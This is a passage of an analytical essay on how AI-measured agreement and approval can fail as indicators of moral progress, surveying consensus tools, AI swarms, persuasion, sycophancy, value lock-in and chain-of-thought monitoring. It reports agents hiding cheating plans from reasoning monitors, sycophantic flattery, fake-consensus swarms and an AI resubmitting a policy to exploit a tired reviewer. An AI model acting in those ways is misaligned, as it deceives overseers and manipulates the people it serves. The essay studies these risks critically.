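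As a replacement they propose the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A coalition with a share t of the people needs more than 1 − t of the alternatives, so one with 30% of the people needs more than 70%. In the example, everyone who dislikes the insult prefers the other 99% of the drafts, so any coalition of them with more than 1% of the people can block it. Chooi and colleagues tested this idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. Standard voting rules, including Schulze, sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would have blocked.

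The test provides little evidence of how often this happens among real people. The proposal does at least give "common ground" an exact meaning, and they are right to complain that it lacks one. It protects a minority from statements that minority strongly dislikes, so an AI couldn't satisfy it by appealing to only 51% of the public. An AI could still satisfy it with platitudes, since hardly anybody ranks a platitude below most of the alternatives. The result also depends on which alternatives the language model drafts. If the model seldom drafts anything a minority would welcome, that minority has few statements to prefer and so little power to block.

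### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but objects to the aim of generating consensus. He thinks it raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into the system. In Zaghouani's summary of the argument, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal deliberation should be organized to reach. Consensus is presumably a precondition because people can't argue productively without accepting some common rules for giving reasons.

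If moral progress is measured by consensus, anyone who breaks a consensus lowers the score. When campaigners in Britain began to attack the slave trade in the 1780s, they created bitter disagreement about a practice that had been widely accepted. A measure of agreement would have recorded this as moral decline. An AI maximizing that measure would have looked for wording that both the campaigners and the slave traders could accept, perhaps a joint commitment to humane conditions on the ships.

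Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* makes a related criticism of the evidence. The designers built the Habermas Machine to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as a sign that deliberation had worked. By that standard, agreement on a mistaken view would also have counted as a sign of success.

Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of objection in their 2026 paper, though they don't discuss Volpe. By "common ground" they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they are deep personal beliefs. A statement of common ground can also record the group's disagreements, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticize and reject, and say that AI shouldn't force differing opinions into one perspective or manipulate people into agreeing.

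This is a reasonable defence of the machine as a tool for discussion, but it includes the concession that endorsement of a group statement is poor evidence of moral convergence. A vegetarian and a poultry farmer can both accept "farms should treat hens better than they do now" as a starting point for negotiations without either changing their view. The evidence that participants' own positions shifted is more relevant to moral progress, but this was measured separately, and a ministry that counted endorsed statements would miss it. Zaghouani suggests that every statement should name the value conflicts it leaves unresolved, which would at least let readers see when people agree on little.

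Two further weaknesses would matter once agreement had consequences. The machine relies on people describing their opinions sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues expect that some would learn to misdescribe them to influence the result. Hostile text in the contributions can also bias AI-written consensus statements. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies this vulnerability in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British deliberation experiment.

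### When AI delegates do the agreeing

In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions. On HABERMOLT, the platform that Low and colleagues deployed, an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join deliberations while the user is away. The agents also propose and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

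Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning that reaches 1 when their numerical representations point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative and 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all the agents involved had substantial notes on their users.

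Agents with longer notes about their users produced opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of language models, were as similar to one another as the platform's own agents were. Low and colleagues suggest that the agents are expressing the models' default views on a topic instead of the users' views.

The comparison rests on only 33 opinions from topic-specific interviews, and users who completed an interview may differ from those who didn't. Similarity of wording is also different from the correlation r in the formula for effective opinions, so we can't calculate how many independent opinions the 54 agents were equivalent to. Still, this is close to a direct observation of lost independence. A consensus measure would have given the agents a good score partly because of the tendencies of the underlying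 language models, even though nobody on the platform was trying to raise agreement.

### Synthetic consensus

Fake participants can produce agreement without any real users. In January 2026, *Science* published a warning about them by 22 researchers from computer science, psychology and other fields, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

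They expect such swarms to produce what they call "synthetic consensus". The agents would introduce the same claim into many separate online communities, in language suited to each, and like one another's posts to make the claim appear popular. A person who saw conservatives, socialists and parents of young children all making the claim might reasonably conclude that each group had reached it independently. Because people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, some would adopt the claim and pass it on, and the fake agreement would lead to real agreement.

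Schroeder and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of independence, because the accuracy of a crowd's combined judgment depends on it. In the formula, accounts that express one operator's view have r = 1, so 3,000 of them count as one opinion. The public cannot know r. Platforms used to detect fake accounts partly by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as identical posts at identical times. A swarm can avoid that check by varying its slang and schedule, so apparent independence is another indicator that an operator can optimize for.

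All of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say so. They present the harms as conditional claims that may come about, especially where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and they mention developments that could limit them, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. What they report as having happened already is more modest:

- During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.
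- Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now influence debates.
- Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings.
- A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers. Its apparent purpose is to get them into the training data of language models.

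None of these is a case of a swarm manufacturing moral agreement. The Twitter operation suggests that fake opinion can be abundant and have very little effect. But the operation relied on human labour, and Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slowness of that labour limited it in ways that AI would not.

If a government uses a language model to estimate what the public believes, or to predict how citizens would rank a set of statements, invented opinions from the Pravda network in the model's training data could distort the result even if no citizen has read them. The *Science* article does not measure the size of this distortion.

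A ministry, and not only a hostile state, could end up operating such accounts. It might let an AI manage its outreach on the hen consultation and reward the AI for recorded support. If the AI can open accounts and keeps the ones that precede a rise in support, it could build a small swarm that no official asked for.

### If agreement makes a judgment right

So far agreement has served as evidence of something else. Some philosophers think instead that a moral judgment is right because people would agree on it. On this view M might seem to constitute G, which would rule out a Goodhart effect.

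Kitcher means agreement in an ideal conversation with full information, which a poll can't record. On Habermas's view, as Zaghouani summarizes it, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A consultation, a vote or a Habermas Machine session records only actual agreement, and every method in the table above moves that agreement further from what these theories require. Excluding farmers violates the requirement that everyone affected takes part, a one-sided briefing violates the requirement of full information, and an invented citizen can't agree to anything. For these philosophers, measured agreement is only an indicator, though probably a better one than most.

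An AI could try to close the gap by predicting what people would say in an ideal conversation. The Habermas Machine's reward model already does something similar on a small scale by predicting how group members would rank statements they haven't seen. But the prediction then becomes the new measure, and nobody can hold the ideal conversation to check it, whereas members of a real group can at least reject a statement they dislike.

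Defining what is right for a society as whatever it actually agrees on would close the gap only in cases of persuasion and exclusion, and only by approving of the results. Under this definition, an AI that talked everyone out of their objections to cages would have made cages acceptable, and so would one that drove the objectors out of the country. Vague statements, false declarations and invented citizens would still be failures, because they raise the measure without changing what the society believes. The definition also leaves little room for moral progress, since it implies that the campaigners against the slave trade were wrong until their society agreed with them.

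Revel and Pénigaud raise a difficulty for every version. They argue that a people has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Some representations of that will are more reasonable than others, but different questions, samples and voting rules yield different ones. They conclude that the outputs of AI tools should serve as compasses, and warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. If they are right, an AI that can choose among several defensible procedures can pick the one that yields the most measured agreement. A realist could call the result mistaken, but someone who thinks agreement is what makes a judgment right would need a reason to prefer one of those procedures other than the agreement it produces.

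## AI that changes the moral judgments used to certify progress

People decide whether an indicator of moral progress still works by comparing it with their own moral judgment. An auditor who concludes that a law recognises a river without protecting it relies on a view of what protection requires. An AI that can change that view can make a bad result look good to the auditor.

Suppose a ministry's AI recommends relaxing the rules on caged hens, and the ministry does so although most people object. For two years the same AI answers people's questions about farming, and a survey then finds that 70% of them think the change was right. The survey isn't an independent test of the policy, because the AI that recommended it also helped to produce the answers. Checking for fraud wouldn't reveal this problem, because these respondents, unlike the frightened respondents and invented citizens in earlier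 examples, exist and mean what they say. Later approval is still often a reasonable sign of progress. For example, almost everybody now endorses the abolition of slavery, which many people opposed at the time.

### One person with two sets of values

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In Carroll and colleagues' model, this function depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

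Their simplest example adapts easily to the hens. Anna thinks cages are cruel. Each month an AI can either send her material that makes cages seem harmless or send nothing. With her present values, she rates a month of this material at −100. One month is enough to convert her, and once converted she rates each further month at +100. A month without the material is worth 0 to her either way, and it returns her to her original view. If the AI sends the material for ten months, the total depends on whose ratings count:

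| Whose ratings count | Total over ten months |
|---|---|
| Anna as she was at the start | −1,000 |
| Anna as she feels each month | −100 + 900 = +800 |
| Anna as she is at the end | +1,000 |

Sending nothing scores 0 in every row. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values. If Anna's starting and final values get equal weight, the result is a tie, so even a tiny change in the weights decides whether the AI should convert her.

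In the original example, the person is called Bob and the material is conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can reach a different verdict about a different story with the same ratings. Suppose campaigners send an eighteenth-century sugar merchant testimony from people enslaved on the plantations. He hates reading it at first and is later grateful for it. His ratings match Anna's exactly, yet most people would call his change of mind moral progress. Ratings from before and after a change therefore can't show whether someone has learned something or been misled.

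An AI that plans further ahead has more to gain from converting people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two states of mind and a permanent change. An AI that maximizes ratings as people give them will convert a person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average rating after conversion can exceed the best average available without it. In Anna's case, three months is far enough. Moral progress usually takes decades, so a sensible designer would want a system that optimizes for it to plan over a long period. A shorter horizon prevents slow persuasion, but it encourages tricks that raise ratings immediately and do their damage later, as clickbait does.

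### Eight rules for choosing between selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it could mean to align an AI with someone whose preferences change.

| What the AI maximizes | What it does to Anna | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at each moment | Converts her | It favours values that are easy to satisfy |
| Her ratings at the end | Converts her | It ignores what she thought beforehand |
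| Her ratings at the start | Leaves her alone | If she had started with a mistaken view, it would keep her there |
| Ratings by the selves she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone | It can't aim at any improvement beyond that |
| Her ratings at each moment, using only plans that don't alter how her values develop | Leaves her alone | It may allow the AI to do hardly anything |
| Her rating of the next step only | Leaves her alone | It still allows quick tricks |
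| Ratings by one privileged set of values | Depends on the values | Somebody has to decide which values are right |
| Nothing, unless every possible self rates the plan at least as highly as inaction | Leaves her alone | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

They conclude that all eight either permit influence that people may not want or are impractically cautious. Most of the rules that protect Anna would also have stopped the merchant from receiving the testimony. Relying on someone's starting values doesn't even guarantee that those values survive. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI fulfills this ambition, and he then hates the life.

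Carroll and colleagues built these examples to show that each rule can fail, so the examples don't show how often it would. The examples also assume that the AI knows every rating and how each action changes it. No developer knows this, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it.

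Existing training methods resemble some of these rules. Training a chatbot on human feedback, for example, is close to using ratings at the end, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

### ProgressGym: moral progress as a benchmark

A few researchers have tried to teach AI to pursue moral progress. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes. It uses history to teach systems how values change.

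ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 to train language models that stand in for people of the past. It trains two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each of the nine centuries, for a total of 18 models. It then asks a model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarises the answers as 19 numbers. These measure, for example, whether the model would avoid deceiving people and how much it values loyalty to its group.

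In the most ambitious of their three tests, PG-Coevolve, an AI and a simulated population influence each other. Each round represents a century:

1. The AI puts moral questions to that century's historical model and trains on the answers.
2. The researchers train the simulated population on answers from the next century's historical model, which represents ordinary moral change.
3. They train the population on the AI's answers, which represents the AI's influence.
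4. They compare the population's 19 numbers with those of every century's historical model, and give more credit for resembling later centuries.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, as the HABERMOLT study did. The score is the sum, over all centuries, of the population's highest similarity to that century or any later one. With only three centuries, a population whose similarities from earliest to latest are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the similarities were reversed, it would score 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

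Four of the six training methods that Qiu and colleagues tried on this test scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45. The other two damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers describe all their results as exploratory.

ProgressGym is useful for studying the problem, but an AI could maximize the PG-Coevolve score without giving anyone better reasons for their moral views. The population changes by imitating the AI's text, so repeating a conclusion many times could shift its views as much as arguing for it. The AI could also weaken the effects of the population's historical training. Every historical model began as Llama 3, which had already learned from huge amounts of modern text, and the historical training seems to have had little effect in places. When Qiu and colleagues asked the larger 13th-century model how God and the king were related, it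 described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a person from the 13th century.

An undecided population might also score well. Suppose the later population's answer probabilities on the 19 dimensions average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A population with no moral views that split evenly on every question would then have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the later population.

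A deeper problem is that the score counts resemblance to later people as progress. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they make no assumption about the direction of moral change, but it gives later values more credit simply for being later. The history also stops in 2022, so a population that shared every moral blind spot of that year would get full marks, and one with greater concern for hens than was typical in 2022 could lose points.

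Some of the benchmark's training methods are meant to predict future preferences by extending past trends. One assumes that a preference will keep moving at its recent rate. If the population preferred answer A last century and prefers B now, the method predicts a preference for B two centuries from now that is five times as strong as today's. It makes the same prediction whether people changed their minds because of an argument, a war or a propaganda campaign. Outside the benchmark, once people have talked to AI systems for years, the trend would include the effects of those conversations.

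Qiu and colleagues anticipate several of these difficulties. They warn against overoptimizing "a single, flawed metric of progress" and suggest combining several. They also concede that the historical models reflect past values only weakly and that almost all the text is in English. Extending trends, they add, may not produce new moral concepts, which they think have driven much of history's moral progress.

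### How far AI can move real people

People are harder to change than a language model that learns by imitation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

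Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points with people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points with people who knew less. This result may not extend to experts, but if it does, a panel of experts would be only slightly better protected against AI persuasion than the public.

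The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Hearing more relevant facts is a good reason to change one's mind. But many facts are hard to check in 14 minutes, and someone who hears 20 for one side may not notice that nobody has mentioned the other side's.

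These experiments tested policy opinions, and the researchers told the AI to persuade. An AI adviser may not be told to persuade, but it would have a similar incentive if its reward depended on later approval. The same ability can serve good causes. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

A smaller experiment dealt directly with moral advice. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed one of these answers to people considering a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. People's judgments tended to follow the advice they had read, even when they knew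 a chatbot had written it. About 80% said the advice hadn't affected them.

An AI can also shift opinions without openly giving advice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

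Not all of these effects last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that less than half of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. By contrast, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Even a temporary shift can affect whether progress is certified if the survey takes place the next day. A system that people consult every day could also renew the effect before it fades, though none of these experiments tested that.

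### Flattery that earns approval

The clearest evidence that approval and moral judgment can move in opposite directions comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had voted were in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

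They then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined receiving either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

| Effect of flattery, compared with an AI that didn't flatter | Invented conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
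| Belief that one was in the right | up 62% | up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | down 28% | down 10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | up 9% | up 9% |

The effects were much smaller when the conflict was real. Willingness to make amends fell by 10%, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not whether people apologised. The forum's verdicts reflect mostly American norms, and its members heard only one side of each story. Still, the people who became less willing to make amends rated the AI higher and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who used those ratings to certify an AI's moral advice as good would have chosen the worse adviser.

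The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. If this explains the effect, the replies reduced people's willingness to make amends partly by leaving out the person they had wronged. In many accounts of moral progress, people instead learn to take other perspectives into account.

### Judgments that are unstable anyway

Moral judgments also change when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, drinking and time on the waiting list. The researchers repeated six of the cases within and across sessions, and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.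 On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often in difficult cases.

Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. Choices alone don't show which kind of change has occurred. Some participants appeared to simplify their decisions over time by considering fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become bored.

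An AI can exploit this instability without persuading anyone. Suppose a review panel member would approve a proposed policy 20% of the time, and her answers on different occasions are independent. If the AI can submit the policy three times and needs only one approval, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It could raise that chance by learning when she is tired. Her approval would be sincere, and a record of what the AI told her would show nothing improper.

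### Simulations of value lock-in

So far the AI has moved people towards new judgments. It may also keep them where they are, which could do more harm if their present values are mistaken. Researchers call this lock-in, and they know about it mainly from models and simulations.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs, and attributes it to a feedback loop between people and AI and to too much trust in the AI. To illustrate how these combine, suppose 100 people have each made one independent observation about whether hens suffer in cages. An AI learns from all of them and reports the average. If everyone trusts this report as new evidence, each person is now as confident as 101 observations would justify. When the AI learns from them again, it appears to have 10,100 observations, although there are still only 100. People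 then believe the average is about ten times more precise than it is, so they have less reason to look for more evidence.

In the paper's simulations, such a loop reduced the diversity of knowledge and values before lock-in was complete, so falling diversity could serve as an early warning. The paper also reports some loss of conceptual diversity in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, that coincided with the release of new model versions, and describes this as partial support for its hypothesis. The loss isn't evidence that anybody's moral beliefs became fixed, and it might have occurred because people used the new versions for different tasks.

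*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a many-dimensional space. The values that best suit current social conditions are another point, which drifts over time. People learn from these conditions and from their neighbours, but each assistant pulls its user back towards its record of the user's past values.

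For one person and one assistant, under steady drift, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far the person's values lag behind conditions. Measured in time steps, the lag is

(α + λ) / (λw),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person learns from conditions. With their default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, a person without an assistant is 20 steps behind. An α of 0.1 makes that 40 steps, and an α of 0.5 makes it 120.

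But the gap between the person and the assistant's record is 1/λ, or 10 steps, no matter how strong the pull is. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people judge an assistant by this gap, so they keep trusting it as both fall further behind. They call this a trust trap. Users surveyed in this society would rate the two assistants equally well aligned, though users of the one with the strong pull would be three times as far behind. If the assistant also flatters its users, they notice even less of the gap.

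The delay gets worse if institutions respond to public opinion. Suppose they adjust to public values as quickly as people learn from social conditions. Compared with a case where institutions ignore public opinion, conditions then change half as fast if assistants exert no pull, and a seventh as fast if α is 0.5.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The assistant in the model never offers a good argument or new information, so it can only hold its user back, and a stronger pull always does harm. The model also treats values as better the more closely they fit current conditions. By this standard, a population that quickly learned to accept repression would do well under a repressive government. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no such ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They propose an assistant that weakens its pull when its user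 falls behind, but it would have to know what the user's values ought to be, which people disagree about when the questions are moral.

### Value capture

People can also lose their ability to judge an indicator without any AI arguing with them, because they come to care about the indicator itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. In his account, someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and lets those versions take over their practical reasoning. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier may end up caring mainly about their step count. Nguyen also discusses research on American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking them, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school.

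In an ordinary Goodhart effect, M rises but G doesn't, and people who still care about G can notice and object. After value capture, the people who would have objected judge success by M. For example, an official may join a housing ministry because she wants tenants to live decently. After ten years of weekly reports on life satisfaction, she may sincerely describe a good policy as one that raises the average. If someone asks her whether the indicator still tracks what matters, she will conclude that it does, because she now uses M to judge what matters.

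Value capture differs from the adaptive preferences described earlier because the official hasn't lowered her hopes to fit a bad situation. She may be ambitious, and successful by the standard she has adopted. Value capture can also be hard to distinguish from learning. A new doctor who starts to care about infection rates has adopted a number as a goal, and her patients are better off for it. The difference may be whether she would still notice neglected patients in a ward with low infection rates.

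Nguyen relies on philosophical argument and examples, which don't establish how common value capture is or how quickly it happens. AI could plausibly make it more common. Rankings appear once a year, but an AI assistant can attach a predicted score to every draft an official writes and suggest a change that would raise the score. Officials who accept these suggestions get less practice in deciding for themselves what a good policy is.

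### Moral argument and manipulation

People inevitably influence each other's moral views, and moral progress would hardly be possible if they didn't. The campaigners who sent testimony to the merchant meant to change his values. We can use later approval as evidence only if we can distinguish what happened to him from what happened to Anna. Carroll and colleagues' work suggests two criteria.

Later endorsement, the obvious criterion, treats influence as legitimate if the person is glad of it afterwards. The merchant's case meets this criterion, as it should, but so do Anna's and those of the flattered users who wanted to return to the AI that had made them less willing to apologise. Requiring people to know how the AI influenced them would help in some cases, since someone who learns that an adviser concealed half the evidence may withdraw their approval. But people whose views have changed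 thoroughly can still approve of the influence after learning how it worked. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later stops believing them.

The other criterion, called unambiguous desirability, permits influence only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Anna from the material and the merchant from the testimony, because their present selves object. An AI that followed the rule could teach a willing student, but it couldn't tell a user that he owes his sister an apology if he would rather not hear it. The rule also considers only the judgments of the person being influenced, so the people enslaved on the plantations have no say in whether the merchant hears from them. Giving everyone affected a say would be fairer, but someone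 would first have to decide whose interests count, which is one of the questions that moral progress is supposed to answer.

Endorsement is too permissive a test and unambiguous desirability is too strict. Both fail because they depend only on how people rate the outcome, when how the change came about seems to be what matters. The testimony gave the merchant true information about people he was harming. He could have checked it, and might have found out if it had been false. Anna's material worked by leaving things out, and it might have worked equally well whether or not hens suffer in cages.

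This suggests asking whether the same method could have led people to the opposite conclusion just as easily. It could in Krügel and colleagues' experiment, where advice for and against the sacrifice each persuaded people, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters chose which positions to argue for, so their main results don't show whether the AI would have been equally persuasive on the other side.

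A method that can persuade people of either side isn't necessarily manipulative. Barristers argue for whichever side hires them, and a jury can still learn from hearing both. But when people have heard only one side, their verdict partly reflects who was speaking. The ministry may be entitled to have its AI argue for the hen policy in public if people know whose AI it is, but it can't then count the agreement of people the AI persuaded as independent evidence that the policy was right.

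## Keeping indicators as evidence rather than targets

The survey about the hens was weak evidence because the AI that recommended the policy had also helped to shape the answers. An AI is more likely to shape answers if its training or continued use depends on them. A ministry can therefore protect some of its evidence by keeping it out of the AI's training and out of decisions to select or pay for the AI. A *held-out indicator* is one that plays no part in training or selecting the optimizer.

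The separation can't be complete, since evidence that never affects a decision is useless. If the ministry looks at a held-out survey once and switches the AI off because the result is bad, it has used the survey as evidence. The survey becomes a target if the ministry adjusts the AI, looks again, and repeats this until the result is good.

### How a held-out score leaks back

Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a policy adviser and keeps the one that scores best on a held-out test of moral judgment. The choice has eight possible outcomes, so it passes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information from the test to the chosen version. If the developer then makes eight variations of the winner and chooses again, up to 30 bits pass over ten rounds, enough to single out one of about a billion possible sequences of choices.

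Some of this information reflects real quality and some reflects luck. If no version is really better than any other, and each variation's score differs from its parent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight scores 1.42 points above its parent on average. Later versions keep these chance gains because the questions stay the same, so after ten rounds the score has risen by about 14 points without any real improvement. If the developer had made all 80 variations from the original and chosen once, the score would have risen by only 2.4 points. In either case, testing on a new set of questions would show that the gain was luck.

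Reporting only pass or fail reveals less about a test than reporting a score, because each verdict carries at most one bit. But if the test wrongly passes 5% of bad versions, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a partial remedy called the *reusable holdout*. Analysts see the result on held-out data only when it differs noticeably from the result on their training data, and even then with random noise added. This lets them consult the same held-out data many more times before it stops being informative.

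Leakage isn't always serious. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) then assembled a new test set in the same way. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the classifiers that had improved most on the old photographs had also improved on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder pictures, not to overuse of the old test. But ImageNet's test had 50,000 photographs, so chance had little effect on the scores. A moral test with 200 dilemmas has a standard error of about three points, and people disagree about the right answers.

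A held-out survey can also lose its independence even if the developer never sees the results. Maier and colleagues discuss *performativity*, in which a system changes the environment its data come from. An AI that talks to millions of citizens may influence how they answer surveys, including ones its developer has never heard of.

### Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders

AI developers already try to keep one indicator, the chain of thought, out of training. This is the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, and it can reveal the model's goal. OpenAI found that plans to cheat often appear openly in the chain of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

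OpenAI tested this on programming tasks. A monitor using the language model GPT-4o read the reasoning of the more capable o3-mini and flagged its cheating far more effectively than a monitor that looked only at actions and outputs. The researchers then reduced agents' reward when the monitor found a plan to cheat in their reasoning. Weak optimization made the agents more capable and better behaved, but under strong optimization they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Their reasoning looked cleaner, and the developer lost its best evidence of the cheating that remained.

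OpenAI therefore advised against strong optimization of the reasoning itself, and thezvi quotes and welcomes this advice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with contributors from several AI developers, also warns that this source of evidence may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In late September 2026, OpenAI included the advice among the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which aims at structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model.

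Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training for several released models, and Anthropic found the same in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a *monitorability score*, which measures how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, had stayed fairly constant.

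Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and its author says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But the review describes how both measurements could have missed real damage. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning this while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. The author guesses there is about a 3% chance that the training suppressed statements of this kind.

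A moral indicator's average can stay the same while rare signals disappear, such as reports of torture from one prisoner in a thousand.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning doesn't completely isolate it from training pressure either. Redwood Research notes that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on hidden habits, and that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their chatbot began to justify its harmful advice in reasoning that nobody had scored.

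The monitorability score could itself become a target. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed that developers be required to meet certain criteria before their models exceed an agreed capability limit, with the first set focusing on whether the models can be monitored. This requirement is sensible, particularly because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. But it would also give every developer a reason to look for model versions that merely score well.

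### What Manheim's strategies cost in public life

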